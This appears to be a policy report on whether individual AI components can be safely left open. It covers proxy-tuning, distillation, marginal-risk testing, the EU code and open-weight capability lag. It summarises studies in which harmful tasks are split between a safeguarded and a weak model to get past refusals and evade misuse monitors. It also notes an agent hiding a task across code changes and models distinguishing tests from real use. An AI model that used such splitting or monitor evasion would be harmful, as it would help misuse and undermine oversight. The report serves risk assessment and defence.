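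The researchers call this proxy-tuning. They applied it to an untuned Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights, using Meta's published 7-billion-weight versions with and without chat training. To measure the result, they calculated how much of the gap to Meta's own 70-billion-weight chat model it closed:

share of gap closed = (proxy-tuned − untuned) ÷ (directly tuned − untuned)

Proxy-tuning closed an average of 88% of the gap across ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and safety, but the share varied by skill. It was about 97% for following open-ended instructions and only 53% for school maths. Programming results were weaker still. A large model steered by a small model specialised in code scored 70.7% on a coding test, hardly better than the small model alone (68.9%) and far below a large model that Meta had trained on code directly (89.2%). This suggests that the method transfers a way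 of answering more easily than a difficult skill.

In the chat experiment, steering also carried over the small model's safety training, and the share of toxic answers on one test fell from 67% to zero. The formula is the same whatever the small model has learned, so steering could also carry over behaviour that a large model's developer did not intend.

Full proxy-tuning requires the large model's scores for every token in its vocabulary. A company that hosts a model can withhold these scores, but withholding them is much harder when the model's weights are open. Withholding most of the scores reduces the risk but may not remove it. The same team steered GPT-3.5 using scores for only the five most likely tokens at each step, and this improved its answers to questions about recent events.

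The original method also required the models to share a vocabulary, the list of tokens they read and write. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this requirement by combining predictions one byte at a time. It used OLMo 2 models with 1 billion weights to steer Llama 3.1 8B, which comes from a different developer. The combination consistently outperformed both the base Llama model and the small tuned model.

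### How many add-ons are already public?

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) studied about 2 million models on Hugging Face, the leading public repository, and traced which ones were built from others. IBM's Granite 3.1 model had 146 derivatives, many by outside contributors. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of downloads go to models at least two modifications away from the original. A regulator who wants to know what such a model contains has to trace each modification.

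*The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) puts the number of adapters on Hugging Face at hundreds of thousands, but any one model has far fewer. The researchers chose the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B because it had the most adapters. They excluded those that lacked licence information, used other file formats, were made for other kinds of task or had faulty files, which left 958. Someone who ignored licences could use more, but still only a small fraction of the total.

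*Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) examined records from commercial image generators and found that about 90% of adapters worked with only one or two base models. It also found that 5% of adapters accounted for 53.5% of use, so a host could cover more than half of use by checking a small share of the files. But this would do little against someone who needs only one obscure adapter or can train their own. The counts don't show how many adapters add a capability anyone would want to restrict.

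### When the model lacks the skill

Add-ons often achieve little with a model that can't do the underlying task. In the simulated network attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models, stopped improving before it reached the token limit. McFadyen and colleagues think it had reached the limit of its ability. On HealthBench, a set of difficult medical conversations, raising the token budget from 16,000 to 10 million added only 0.3 points. The researchers caution that a different harness might have produced larger gains.

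Prompting has a similar limit. Davidson and colleagues note that worked examples help large models much more than small ones, and that asking for step-by-step reasoning usually helps larger models more. They also describe 2023 tests in which agent software helped models search files for a password, but no agent could complete harder tasks such as creating a Bitcoin wallet.

This limit is weaker when the add-on does the difficult part itself, as a calculator does for a model that is bad at arithmetic. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) had stronger models write harnesses for a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, to use on tests of understanding what other people believe. Some harnesses kept track of those beliefs or moved predictable parts of the problem into ordinary code. GPT-5.4-mini improved when it wrote its own harness, but it improved much more when a stronger model wrote one. The harnesses targeted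 common mistakes on these tests, so they might not help as much elsewhere.

A test with today's models can also underestimate what an add-on will do for the next model. In July 2026, retained reasoning and compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games from 13.3% to 38.3%, still below the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average human tester. About five weeks later, GPT-6 Astra scored above 96% at every effort setting with a harness that had the same two features. Astra played a different set of games, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but anyone who had judged these features by their effect on Sol would have expected a much lower score.

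## Can low-risk models be combined to do what none does alone?

Two models that each look low-risk can produce harmful work together if one has the skill and the other lacks safeguards. Proxy-tuning needs a large model's scores for each possible token, but combining models this way needs only the ordinary answers any customer receives. Researchers have split harmful tasks between two models and have trained open-weight models on a safeguarded model's harmless answers. American developers say Chinese companies have collected such answers on a far larger scale, mainly to build competing products.

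### Splitting a task between two models

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) argues that many harmful tasks combine hard but harmless steps with easy but harmful ones. A capable model with strong safeguards will do the hard steps because it has no reason to refuse them, and a weak model with poor safeguards will do the rest. A developer who tested either model alone might find nothing alarming, since the capable model would refuse the whole task and the weak one would try it and fail.

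In the threat model used by Jones and colleagues, an adversary queries the models one at a time, choosing each model and prompt based on the earlier answers. The adversary succeeds by obtaining an output that meets a set condition, such as a working program with a particular security flaw. Jones and colleagues assume that the adversary couldn't simply produce this output without the models. This assumption fits cases where the adversary needs to automate the work or the task is too hard for any person.

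The researchers tested this on four kinds of task: code with a deliberate security flaw, realistic nude images, hacking scripts, and tweets meant to lower a particular user's opinion of a politician. For the code and images, a person decided in advance how to split the work. For the other two, the weak model proposed related harmless tasks, the capable model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples.

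The table gives success rates for some of the pairs. For a model alone, it shows the success rate from a single prompt or, if tested and higher, the rate when the model did all the steps itself. This separates the benefit of combining models from the benefit of splitting a task.

| Task | Weak model alone | Capable model alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a deliberate flaw | Llama 2 70B: 3% | Claude 3 Opus: 0% | 43% |
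| Code with a deliberate flaw | Mistral 7B: 24% | Claude 3 Opus: 0% | 50% |
| Hacking script | Mixtral 8x7B: 11% | Claude 3 Opus: 2% | 22% |
| Nude image, ordinary activity | Stable Diffusion v1.5: 4% | DALL-E 3: 0% | 14% |
| Nude image, unrealistic setting | Stable Diffusion v1.5: 2% | DALL-E 3: 0% | 30% |
| Nude image, yoga on a beach | Stable Diffusion v1.5: 12% | DALL-E 3: 1% | 54% |

The first row is the clearest case of two low-risk models becoming risky together. In the second row, Mistral 7B already succeeded about a quarter of the time alone, so it was hardly safe. Combining models didn't always help much. Llama 2 13B reached only 4% on flawed code even with Claude 3 Opus, because the weak model still has to do its own part well. Mixtral did no better with Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest of the three Claude models, than alone.

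For the tweets, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral 7B together beat either model alone. Their advantage was 5% when the tweets targeted one user and 33% when the same tweets had to work on two. This is the weakest of the four experiments, because GPT-4 simulated the users from the tweet histories of accounts in a Russian disinformation operation. GPT-4 also judged the code and scripts, while the researchers rated the images without knowing how each was made. The researchers made only limited attempts to jailbreak the capable models with prompts that get around their refusals. For some of these tasks, a good jailbreak might have worked better than a second model.

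### Harder questions and newer models

These models are now several generations old. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested the same strategy on models up to GPT-5 and with harder tasks. They measured what the capable model adds:

misuse uplift = success rate with the capable model − success rate of the weak model alone

A test can detect uplift only if the weak model fails it. The researchers therefore generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept those that capable models could answer, safety-trained models refused, and weak models usually got wrong. This left 50 multiple-choice biology questions, plus some on cybersecurity. On the biology questions, the weak model alone did little better than guessing.

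| Capable model | Correct when asked directly | Correct with the best jailbreak tested | Correct when the weak model split the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 47% | 46% |
| o3 | 31% | 57% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 89% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 51% |

The low scores in the first column reflect refusals, which count as wrong answers. GPT-5's uplift is therefore 51% minus the weak model's near-guessing score, which comes to much less than 50 percentage points. Splitting questions beat jailbreaks by the widest margin with GPT-5, which resisted jailbreaks best. GPT-5 refused nearly all of the original questions but answered about 48% of the smaller ones.

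The uplift on the refused questions came from the information in the capable model's answers, not from breaking the questions into steps. Brown and colleagues checked this with questions that the capable model was willing to answer directly, and splitting those questions lowered its score.

Splitting a task also makes misuse harder to detect. The researchers trained a filter on examples of jailbreaks and split tasks, then measured how often it rated a harmful request as more suspicious than a harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5. The filter scored 0.89 on jailbreaks but only 0.76 on split tasks, whose individual questions look much like questions a student might ask.

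A defence that kept each user's most suspicious past requests and had a second model judge them together improved the score from 0.71 to 0.86 with the stronger of two judges. This requires the company to connect all of a person's requests, so someone with several accounts might avoid it. Users who mixed harmful requests with many harmless ones also caused far more false alarms.

False alarms matter because attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of a service's 10 million users are attackers, and a monitor catches all of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only 1% of the flagged users would be attackers. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) therefore treats the share of attacks caught at a fixed rate of false alarms as a key measure. It also describes a 2026 study of an agent that spread a hidden task over many code changes.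 Monitors that were only shown more history missed the task, but one that kept a running record of suspicious signs caught it.

Even with good monitoring, the company that hosts the capable model sees only the harmless steps, because the attacker can use the weak model to do the harmful ones on their own computer.

### Training on a safeguarded model's answers

An attacker who splits tasks needs the hosted model every time, so the host can end the misuse by closing the account. Training an open-weight model on the hosted model's answers removes that dependence. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether harmless answers could give an open-weight model a harmful skill.

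They collected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to harmless chemistry questions and removed any about compounds that might be useful for weapons. They then used the remaining answers to fine-tune versions of four open-weight models whose refusal training had already been removed, and tested each model on eight chemical weapons tasks. Like the proxy-tuning researchers, they calculated the share of a gap that the training closed, in this case between the original open-weight model and a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

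The best result was 39%, for Llama 3.3 70B, and the lowest was 25%, for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Using answers from a stronger source model, Claude 4 Opus, released less than a year after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raised the result for Llama 3.3 70B to 71%, still measured against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. More data also helped on average, but performance on some tasks stopped improving after 500 examples, while on others it was still rising at 10,000.

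Answers from the closest harmless field recovered 34% of the gap, while answers about biology or a more distant branch of chemistry recovered 7–17%. This difference is good evidence that Llama learned some chemistry and did not just copy Claude's confident style.

Safeguards on the source model reduced the gain. Llama recovered 51% of the gap when the researchers trained it on harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead, so restricting the data to harmless answers cut the gain by about a third. But harmless answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus produced a larger gain than harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

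Stricter filtering blocked harmless questions and didn't solve the problem. A version of Claude with an additional classifier refused 99.92% of the original harmless questions, and even refused to name the easiest and safest chemical to make. The researchers then wrote a different set of harmless questions that the classifier mostly allowed. Training on Claude's answers to these recovered 49% of the gap, compared with 47% for an unguarded model's answers to ordinary chemistry questions.

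These percentages are shares of the gap between two models, neither of which performs at expert level. On harmless procedures, Llama scored 0.8 by the same method, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2.6, and published procedures that experts had checked scored 4.6. A model that closed the whole gap could therefore still give instructions that fail. Another model graded the instructions, and it agreed with human experts' preferences 88% of the time but caught only about half of the mistakes the researchers had planted. Nobody tested any of the instructions in a laboratory.

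### Would a textbook do as well?

One objection is that an attacker could get the same help from a textbook or a search engine, so the capable model adds little. This seems right for many of the tasks researchers have used to measure misuse. Brown and colleagues found that web searches and unrestricted open-weight models were enough to solve most existing safety tests. Similarly, of their own 1,227 biology questions that capable models could answer and safety-trained models refused, only 50 remained after they removed those that weak models could often answer.

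The same problem affects real cases. Before an explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, the perpetrator asked ChatGPT several questions, including whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Brown and colleagues use this to show that misuse can consist of ordinary-looking requests. The case does show that, but it is poor evidence of uplift because a search engine could have answered the fireworks question just as well.

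To test the objection, Kaunismaa and colleagues fine-tuned the same open-weight models on 14 million tokens of public chemistry textbooks, compared with 9.7 million tokens of Claude's answers. They also trained each model on its own answers to see whether the procedure alone would help. Both alternatives produced small gains or made the models worse, and training on Claude's answers worked better for all four models.

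That is strong evidence against the simplest version of the objection, but the textbooks only covered school and undergraduate material. A determined attacker could also read the professional literature, and published procedures scored well above Claude's answers in the researchers' test. Claude's answers were also worked responses to questions, which may be easier for a model to learn from than textbook pages. The capable model might therefore be helping partly by putting public knowledge into a convenient form. That would still be useful to an attacker, but the attacker could then replace the hosted model with other sources, given some effort.

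Both studies compare models only with other models, so neither measured how much more a person could do with a combination of models than with a library and a search engine. The advantage of combining models also depends on how much more capable the hosted model is than the open-weight one, since the hosted model's answers add nothing if the open-weight model can already do the task.

### Distillation on an industrial scale

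A hosted model's ordinary answers can act as a lower-tier part, even if its weights never leave the developer's servers. Anyone with an account can collect these answers and use them to extend an open-weight model's capabilities. The developer can close the account, but it can't recall the answers or a model already trained on them.

This kind of distillation became a dispute between governments in 2026. According to Just Security, three leading American developers disclosed large extraction campaigns in February. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers about coding, reasoning and tool use. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once.

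The claims grew in September. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) covers an Anthropic report that accused seven Chinese laboratories, and Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives more of the report's figures. The same week, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

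| Source and date | Accused | Claimed scale |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| Anthropic, September 2026, in The Straits Times | Alibaba | Over 151 million exchanges from May to July, through more than 3,500 accounts |
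| Anthropic, September 2026, in Exame | DeepSeek | Over 12 million exchanges in 14 days in July |
| NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI | Billions of tokens since at least late 2024 |

The Alibaba figure is more than 15,000 times the number of examples in the largest chemistry experiment, although the campaigns targeted much broader skills. The counts come from the developers' own records, and a company may not have trained on every exchange it collected. Anthropic says it identified the laboratories through network addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. Anthropic sells a competing product and supports tighter chip controls, so it has an interest in how large the problem appears.

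How much distillation explains the Chinese models' quality is disputed. The federal agencies call it the core of the six companies' development strategy, and say that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it omits the cost of the data. But they list GPT-5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 first appeared, so GPT-5's answers can only have gone into later versions. The agencies also say that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Moonshot attributes the model's gains to architectural changes.

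A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found that distillation had become a mainstream industrial practice in China, but that it can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects blocking distillation to slow updates to existing models, and chip restrictions to have more effect on the large training runs behind new ones. Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to become a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

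People also disagree about whether distillation is wrong. Reuters notes that it isn't illegal, and Anthropic calls it a legitimate method that developers routinely use on their own models. Anthropic objects to fake accounts, breaches of its terms and use from places where it doesn't offer Claude. Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July that distillation was a standard technique, and that they were open to acting on intellectual property theft. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that many people have accused the American developers of training on others' work without permission. An American company, Thinking Machines, reportedly used a Moonshot model to generate some of its training data.

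For tiered access, the safety claim matters more than the commercial one. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that the danger multiplies if a company publishes the weights. Its example is GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that a US centre assessed GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model yet at cyber tasks, and that Anthropic says Z.AI extracted some of those abilities from American models. The assessment supports the claim about the model's ability but doesn't show how much of that ability came from distillation.

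### Hidden reasoning and altered answers

Developers have responded mainly by protecting the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, which Anthropic considers the most valuable material for distillation. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claimed early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data harvested by 90–99%. The company limits how reasoning can move between accounts, blocks attempts to extract it and bans repeat offenders. It reports a false-positive rate below 0.1% for its classifier and says it has turned away significant revenue.

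The federal agencies recommend better detection and more information sharing between companies. They also advise developers to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful for training. If the suspicion is wrong, an honest customer could receive worse answers without knowing it. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, wrote in July that sanctions would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounts to theft. China has rejected the American accusations and threatened countermeasures, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

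Protecting a model's reasoning does little to protect its final answers, which paying customers need to see. Kaunismaa and colleagues trained their models on no more than 10,000 question-and-answer pairs. Cutting a campaign the size of the one attributed to Alibaba by 99% would still leave about 1.5 million exchanges.

Some collection also starts from genuine use. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently sent some of their customers' questions to Claude and kept the answers for training. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign companies have bought logs of other people's conversations from legitimate accounts. The host may be unable to detect such a sale because the conversations were ordinary when they took place.

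## How can one test whether a part is low-risk?

Before putting a part in a low tier, an official has to find out what people could do by combining it with everything else they can get. A useful test compares whole systems with and without the part, because the experiments on combined models showed that testing the part alone won't reveal what the combination can do.

### A threshold, a budget and a comparison

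For a set of parts S, let C(S) be the highest score that someone can get with those parts on a test of a dangerous ability, and let T be the score at which the ability becomes dangerous. A user can always leave a part out, so adding a part never lowers C. The official also has to state a budget, meaning how much money, computing power and skill the user has.

Part p is safe to leave open only if nobody can obtain, within that budget, a set X for which

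C(X) < T and C(X + p) ≥ T

Here X + p means X together with p. One such set is enough for the part to fail.

A part that fails may still not be worth restricting. If people with the same budget can reach T using other parts, restricting p gains nothing. A restriction keeps them below the threshold only if

C(X) < T for every obtainable X that leaves out p

Whether a part is low-risk can depend on the user's budget. If users must spend $50,000 to replace a restricted part that they could otherwise have downloaded for free, the restriction will stop most hobbyists but not a company.

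*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the extra risk from an open-weight model compared with closed models or older technology, such as web search. A model that gives accurate information about a pathogen adds little risk if the same information is on Wikipedia.

Their framework has six steps. The analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the existing risk and defences, shows what the open model adds, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties. They checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Those six don't establish an added risk on their own, though their findings may still be correct.

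An example from Kapoor and colleagues shows that the answer can differ between parts of the same system. Many open image models run on a laptop, and Kapoor and colleagues think it is generally no longer feasible to keep them from people who want to make sexual images of others without consent. But non-experts can easily use a model that someone else has fine-tuned to produce images of a specific person, and they consider a crackdown on distributing these tailored models both feasible and warranted. In the test's terms, the base model is already in X and the tailored model is p. Restricting p works against people who can't train their own version.

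### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A regulator sets the danger threshold at 50 on some test and considers two add-ons for a public base model.

| Parts | Score | Reaches 50? |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20 | No |
| Base model and adapter | 35 | No |
| Base model and harness | 30 | No |
| Base model, adapter and harness | 60 | Yes |

The adapter adds 15 points when tested alone, and the harness adds 10. Each gain looks minor, and a regulator who added both to the model's original score would expect 45, still below the threshold. The actual score with both parts is 60 because each makes the other more useful. Perhaps the adapter teaches the model a skill that it can use reliably only when the harness lets it check its work.

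How much each part adds to the score depends on the order in which the user installs them. The adapter adds 15 points if installed first and 30 if the harness is already there. The harness adds 10 points if installed first and 25 if installed second. Averaged over both orders, the adapter adds 22.5 points and the harness 17.5. These averages don't help assign a tier, because adding either average to the base model's 20 gives a score below the threshold of 50, even though installing either part when the other is already there raises the score to 60.

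Both parts therefore fail the test. Restricting either one would be enough, since the best score is 30 without the adapter and 35 without the harness. The regulator can restrict the part that is easier to control, or the one whose loss would harm honest users less.

Now suppose a different developer has published an adapter that works equally well. Anyone can combine it with the harness and reach 60, so restricting the original adapter achieves nothing. The restriction would also fail if the substitute scored only 52 with the harness, but it would hold if the substitute scored 45. Restricting the harness would still work in all these cases, until someone published a comparable harness.

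### The worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a test close to this one before releasing gpt-oss, its open-weight language model, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that developers had usually measured how often the released version of an open-weight model refuses dangerous requests. Those refusal rates are little help in predicting what the model can do after someone fine-tunes it.

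The researchers assumed an adversary who had technical expertise, data on the dangerous subject and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this adversary, they trained the larger version of gpt-oss to stop refusing requests. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology, where it could use a web browser, and in hacking, where it could use a browser and a command line.

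The danger threshold was the "High" level in OpenAI's safety framework. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help to create known biological threats, beyond what they could get without the model. The comparison models were the closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below that level, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals. They treated its score as an upper estimate of what an adversary could get by jailbreaking a closed model or splitting a harmful task into harmless steps.

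| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
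| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory protocols | Worse | Better than all three |
| Average of four outside biology tests | About the same | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated networks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

The biology results show why testing the released model can mislead. On the long-answer test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. Fine-tuning hardly helped on hacking tasks. The released model had not been refusing those tasks, and most of its failures were general, such as managing its time badly or giving up on promising approaches.

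Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities of existing open-weight models but did not substantially advance them. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the model. OpenAI was testing its own product, although SecureBio, a non-profit, helped run the four outside biology tests.

The comparison probably overstates the difference between gpt-oss and the other open-weight models, because the researchers fine-tuned only gpt-oss. This errs on the side of caution, but other choices could have made gpt-oss look safer than it is. The harness was simple, the training sets were fairly small, and the researchers didn't try further training on the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original data. That kind of training restored capability in filtered biology models. It may have had little to restore in gpt-oss, though,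 because gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar model whose developers had not cut back the biology data in the same way.

Their most important warning is that a series of small steps can reach a dangerous level if each developer shows only that its model is barely more capable than the last one released. Suppose the best public system scores 41 against a threshold of 50, and each new release adds 3 points, so the third release reaches the threshold. All three would pass a purely marginal comparison, but the third fails the test with a fixed T.

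### What the EU code requires of evaluators

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI turns some of this into written requirements. The code is voluntary, but developers of models with systemic risk can use it to comply with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part.

The code requires evaluators to try to bring out a model's full capabilities, for example by fine-tuning it, adjusting its prompts, giving it tools and a harness, and letting it use more computing power per task. Their methods must at least match those available to the people likely to misuse the model. The methods must also match the model's expected use, including any tools and harnesses that the developer knows people already use with similar models, unless the developer can rule out a similar use. Together, these requirements amount to a rule for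 choosing X. The code also requires developers to check whether safeguards withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning.

When a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin for later improvements and for any of the model's ability that tests missed. The size of the margin can determine whether a part is flagged. In the invented example, a 10-point margin would put the warning line at 40, which neither add-on would reach alone, but a 20-point margin would flag both.

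Two of the code's provisions resemble the marginal comparison. A developer doesn't have to follow its security commitment for a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, since stealing it would gain a thief little. A developer can also do less testing on a model that is about as safe as an earlier "safe reference model", and may disregard minor improvements that don't materially raise the risk. To limit how far such improvements can accumulate, the code requires the reference model to have been on the market before the code's publication or to have passed a full assessment of its own.

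The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reported methods with these requirements. It records practices such as flexible token limits in hacking tests and repeated attempts in tests on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

The code's main gap is that it covers few people. Its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have duties for models with systemic risk. Someone who publishes an adapter, a dataset or a harness normally has no duty to test it. The European Commission's list of signatories includes Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba, which all publish strong open-weight models. A company that hasn't signed must still comply with the Act itself if it puts such a model on the European market.

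### How the answer changes over time

A part's test result can change even if the part doesn't, because better base models keep becoming public. In the invented example, suppose the two add-ons together always add 40 points and the adapter alone adds 15. With a base model that scores 5, the complete system reaches only 45, so both add-ons pass. With a base model that scores 35, the adapter alone raises the score to the threshold of 50. Once a public base model scores 50 by itself, restricting the add-ons no longer keeps anyone below the threshold.

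How quickly this happens depends on how far open-weight models are behind closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, put the lag in hacking at 4 to 7 months. The institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

The institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks and also tested them on longer simulated attacks. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. On The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated network attack, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. The institute considers the longer attacks weaker evidence because it used fewer of them.

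Other estimates vary with the subject and the test:

| Source | What it measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | General capability | 3 months on average |
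| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The lag looks shorter on public tests, possibly because developers can train models on the questions, by accident or on purpose. If so, an official who relies on those tests could conclude too early that a restriction has become pointless.

The answer also depends on prices, because cheaper models make more sets affordable on a given budget. UK AISI estimated that one long run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far.

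The release of Kimi K3, a much larger open-weight model from Moonshot, provided a test of these estimates almost immediately. Moonshot offered it as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment on 23 July. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models succeeded in six and seven.

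On a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The strongest closed models reached it in an average of 20 tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

In these results, Kimi K3 is well behind the best closed models but far ahead of where open-weight models had recently been. Eight months earlier, CAISI had found Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, conclude from the assessment that a few closed models are no longer the only ones that can attack a weakly defended company network from start to finish. They caution that the evaluators had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, so ordinary customers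 couldn't get the same results from them, and that Kimi K3's overall hacking score rests on a single benchmark. The simulated network also has no active defenders and contains a deliberate route for the attacker, so finishing it doesn't show that the model could break into a well-run company.

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed. Officials must therefore also test every later adapter, dataset and harness with Kimi K3. A hacking harness that looked harmless with GLM-5.2 might raise Kimi K3's success rate from one in ten to several in ten, and a test from June 2026 could not have detected this.

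### Limits of the test

Evaluators can prove that a part is dangerous by finding one set of parts that crosses the threshold because of it, but proving that it is safe would require testing every possible set, and there are too many. The 958 usable adapters that researchers collected for one Llama model make 458,403 possible pairs. If each pair needed one run at the $46 that UK AISI estimated for GLM-5.2, testing them all would cost about $21 million. The same adapters make about 146 million groups of three.

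Evaluators can reduce the work by testing a part only with the strongest base models and harnesses. This shortcut is sensible but can miss the worst case, because the parts that are strongest individually don't always make the strongest system.

Even for the sets that evaluators try, the measured C is usually a lower bound, because they may not find the best prompts and tools. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* is meant to reduce this problem. UK AISI thinks its hacking tests slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it didn't optimise its setup for them. The error can be large. GPT-6 Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 37 points when only the harness changed. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that the most advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a good score on a safety test may not reflect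 how a model behaves elsewhere.

Tests can also overstate a model's danger, for example when a benchmark includes no defenders. Some margins of error in the gpt-oss tests were several percentage points wide, so a single score of 48 or 52 against a threshold of 50 would be weak evidence of whether the model is above or below it.

Nobody can test a part with something that doesn't exist yet. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't account for risks that nobody has thought of. They also say that it isn't a complete rule for deciding whether to release a model, since it doesn't weigh the benefits. The test here doesn't weigh them either. A part that fails it may be so useful to hospitals or security teams that a government decides to leave it open and strengthen other defences.

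Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, objects more broadly that fixed risk categories change how developers behave. He argues that a model rated low-risk alone can produce high-risk results inside a larger system, and that companies may split a high-risk system into modules to keep each one below a regulatory threshold. The paper offers no data on how often this happens, but the worked example shows that a company could publish the adapter and the harness separately and truthfully report that neither alone brings the base model to 50.

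*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes setting triggers in advance for new evaluations, because a comparison at release doesn't establish how much harm a model could cause later. The EU code similarly requires developers to update their safety report if a model's capabilities change materially, for example because it gains new tools or more computing power per task. For their most capable models, they must also update it at least every six months, with some exceptions. Open-weight models took about six months to catch up in the hacking tests, so a part could cross the threshold between two scheduled reviews.

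## Which rules would stop lower-tier parts from undoing a restriction?

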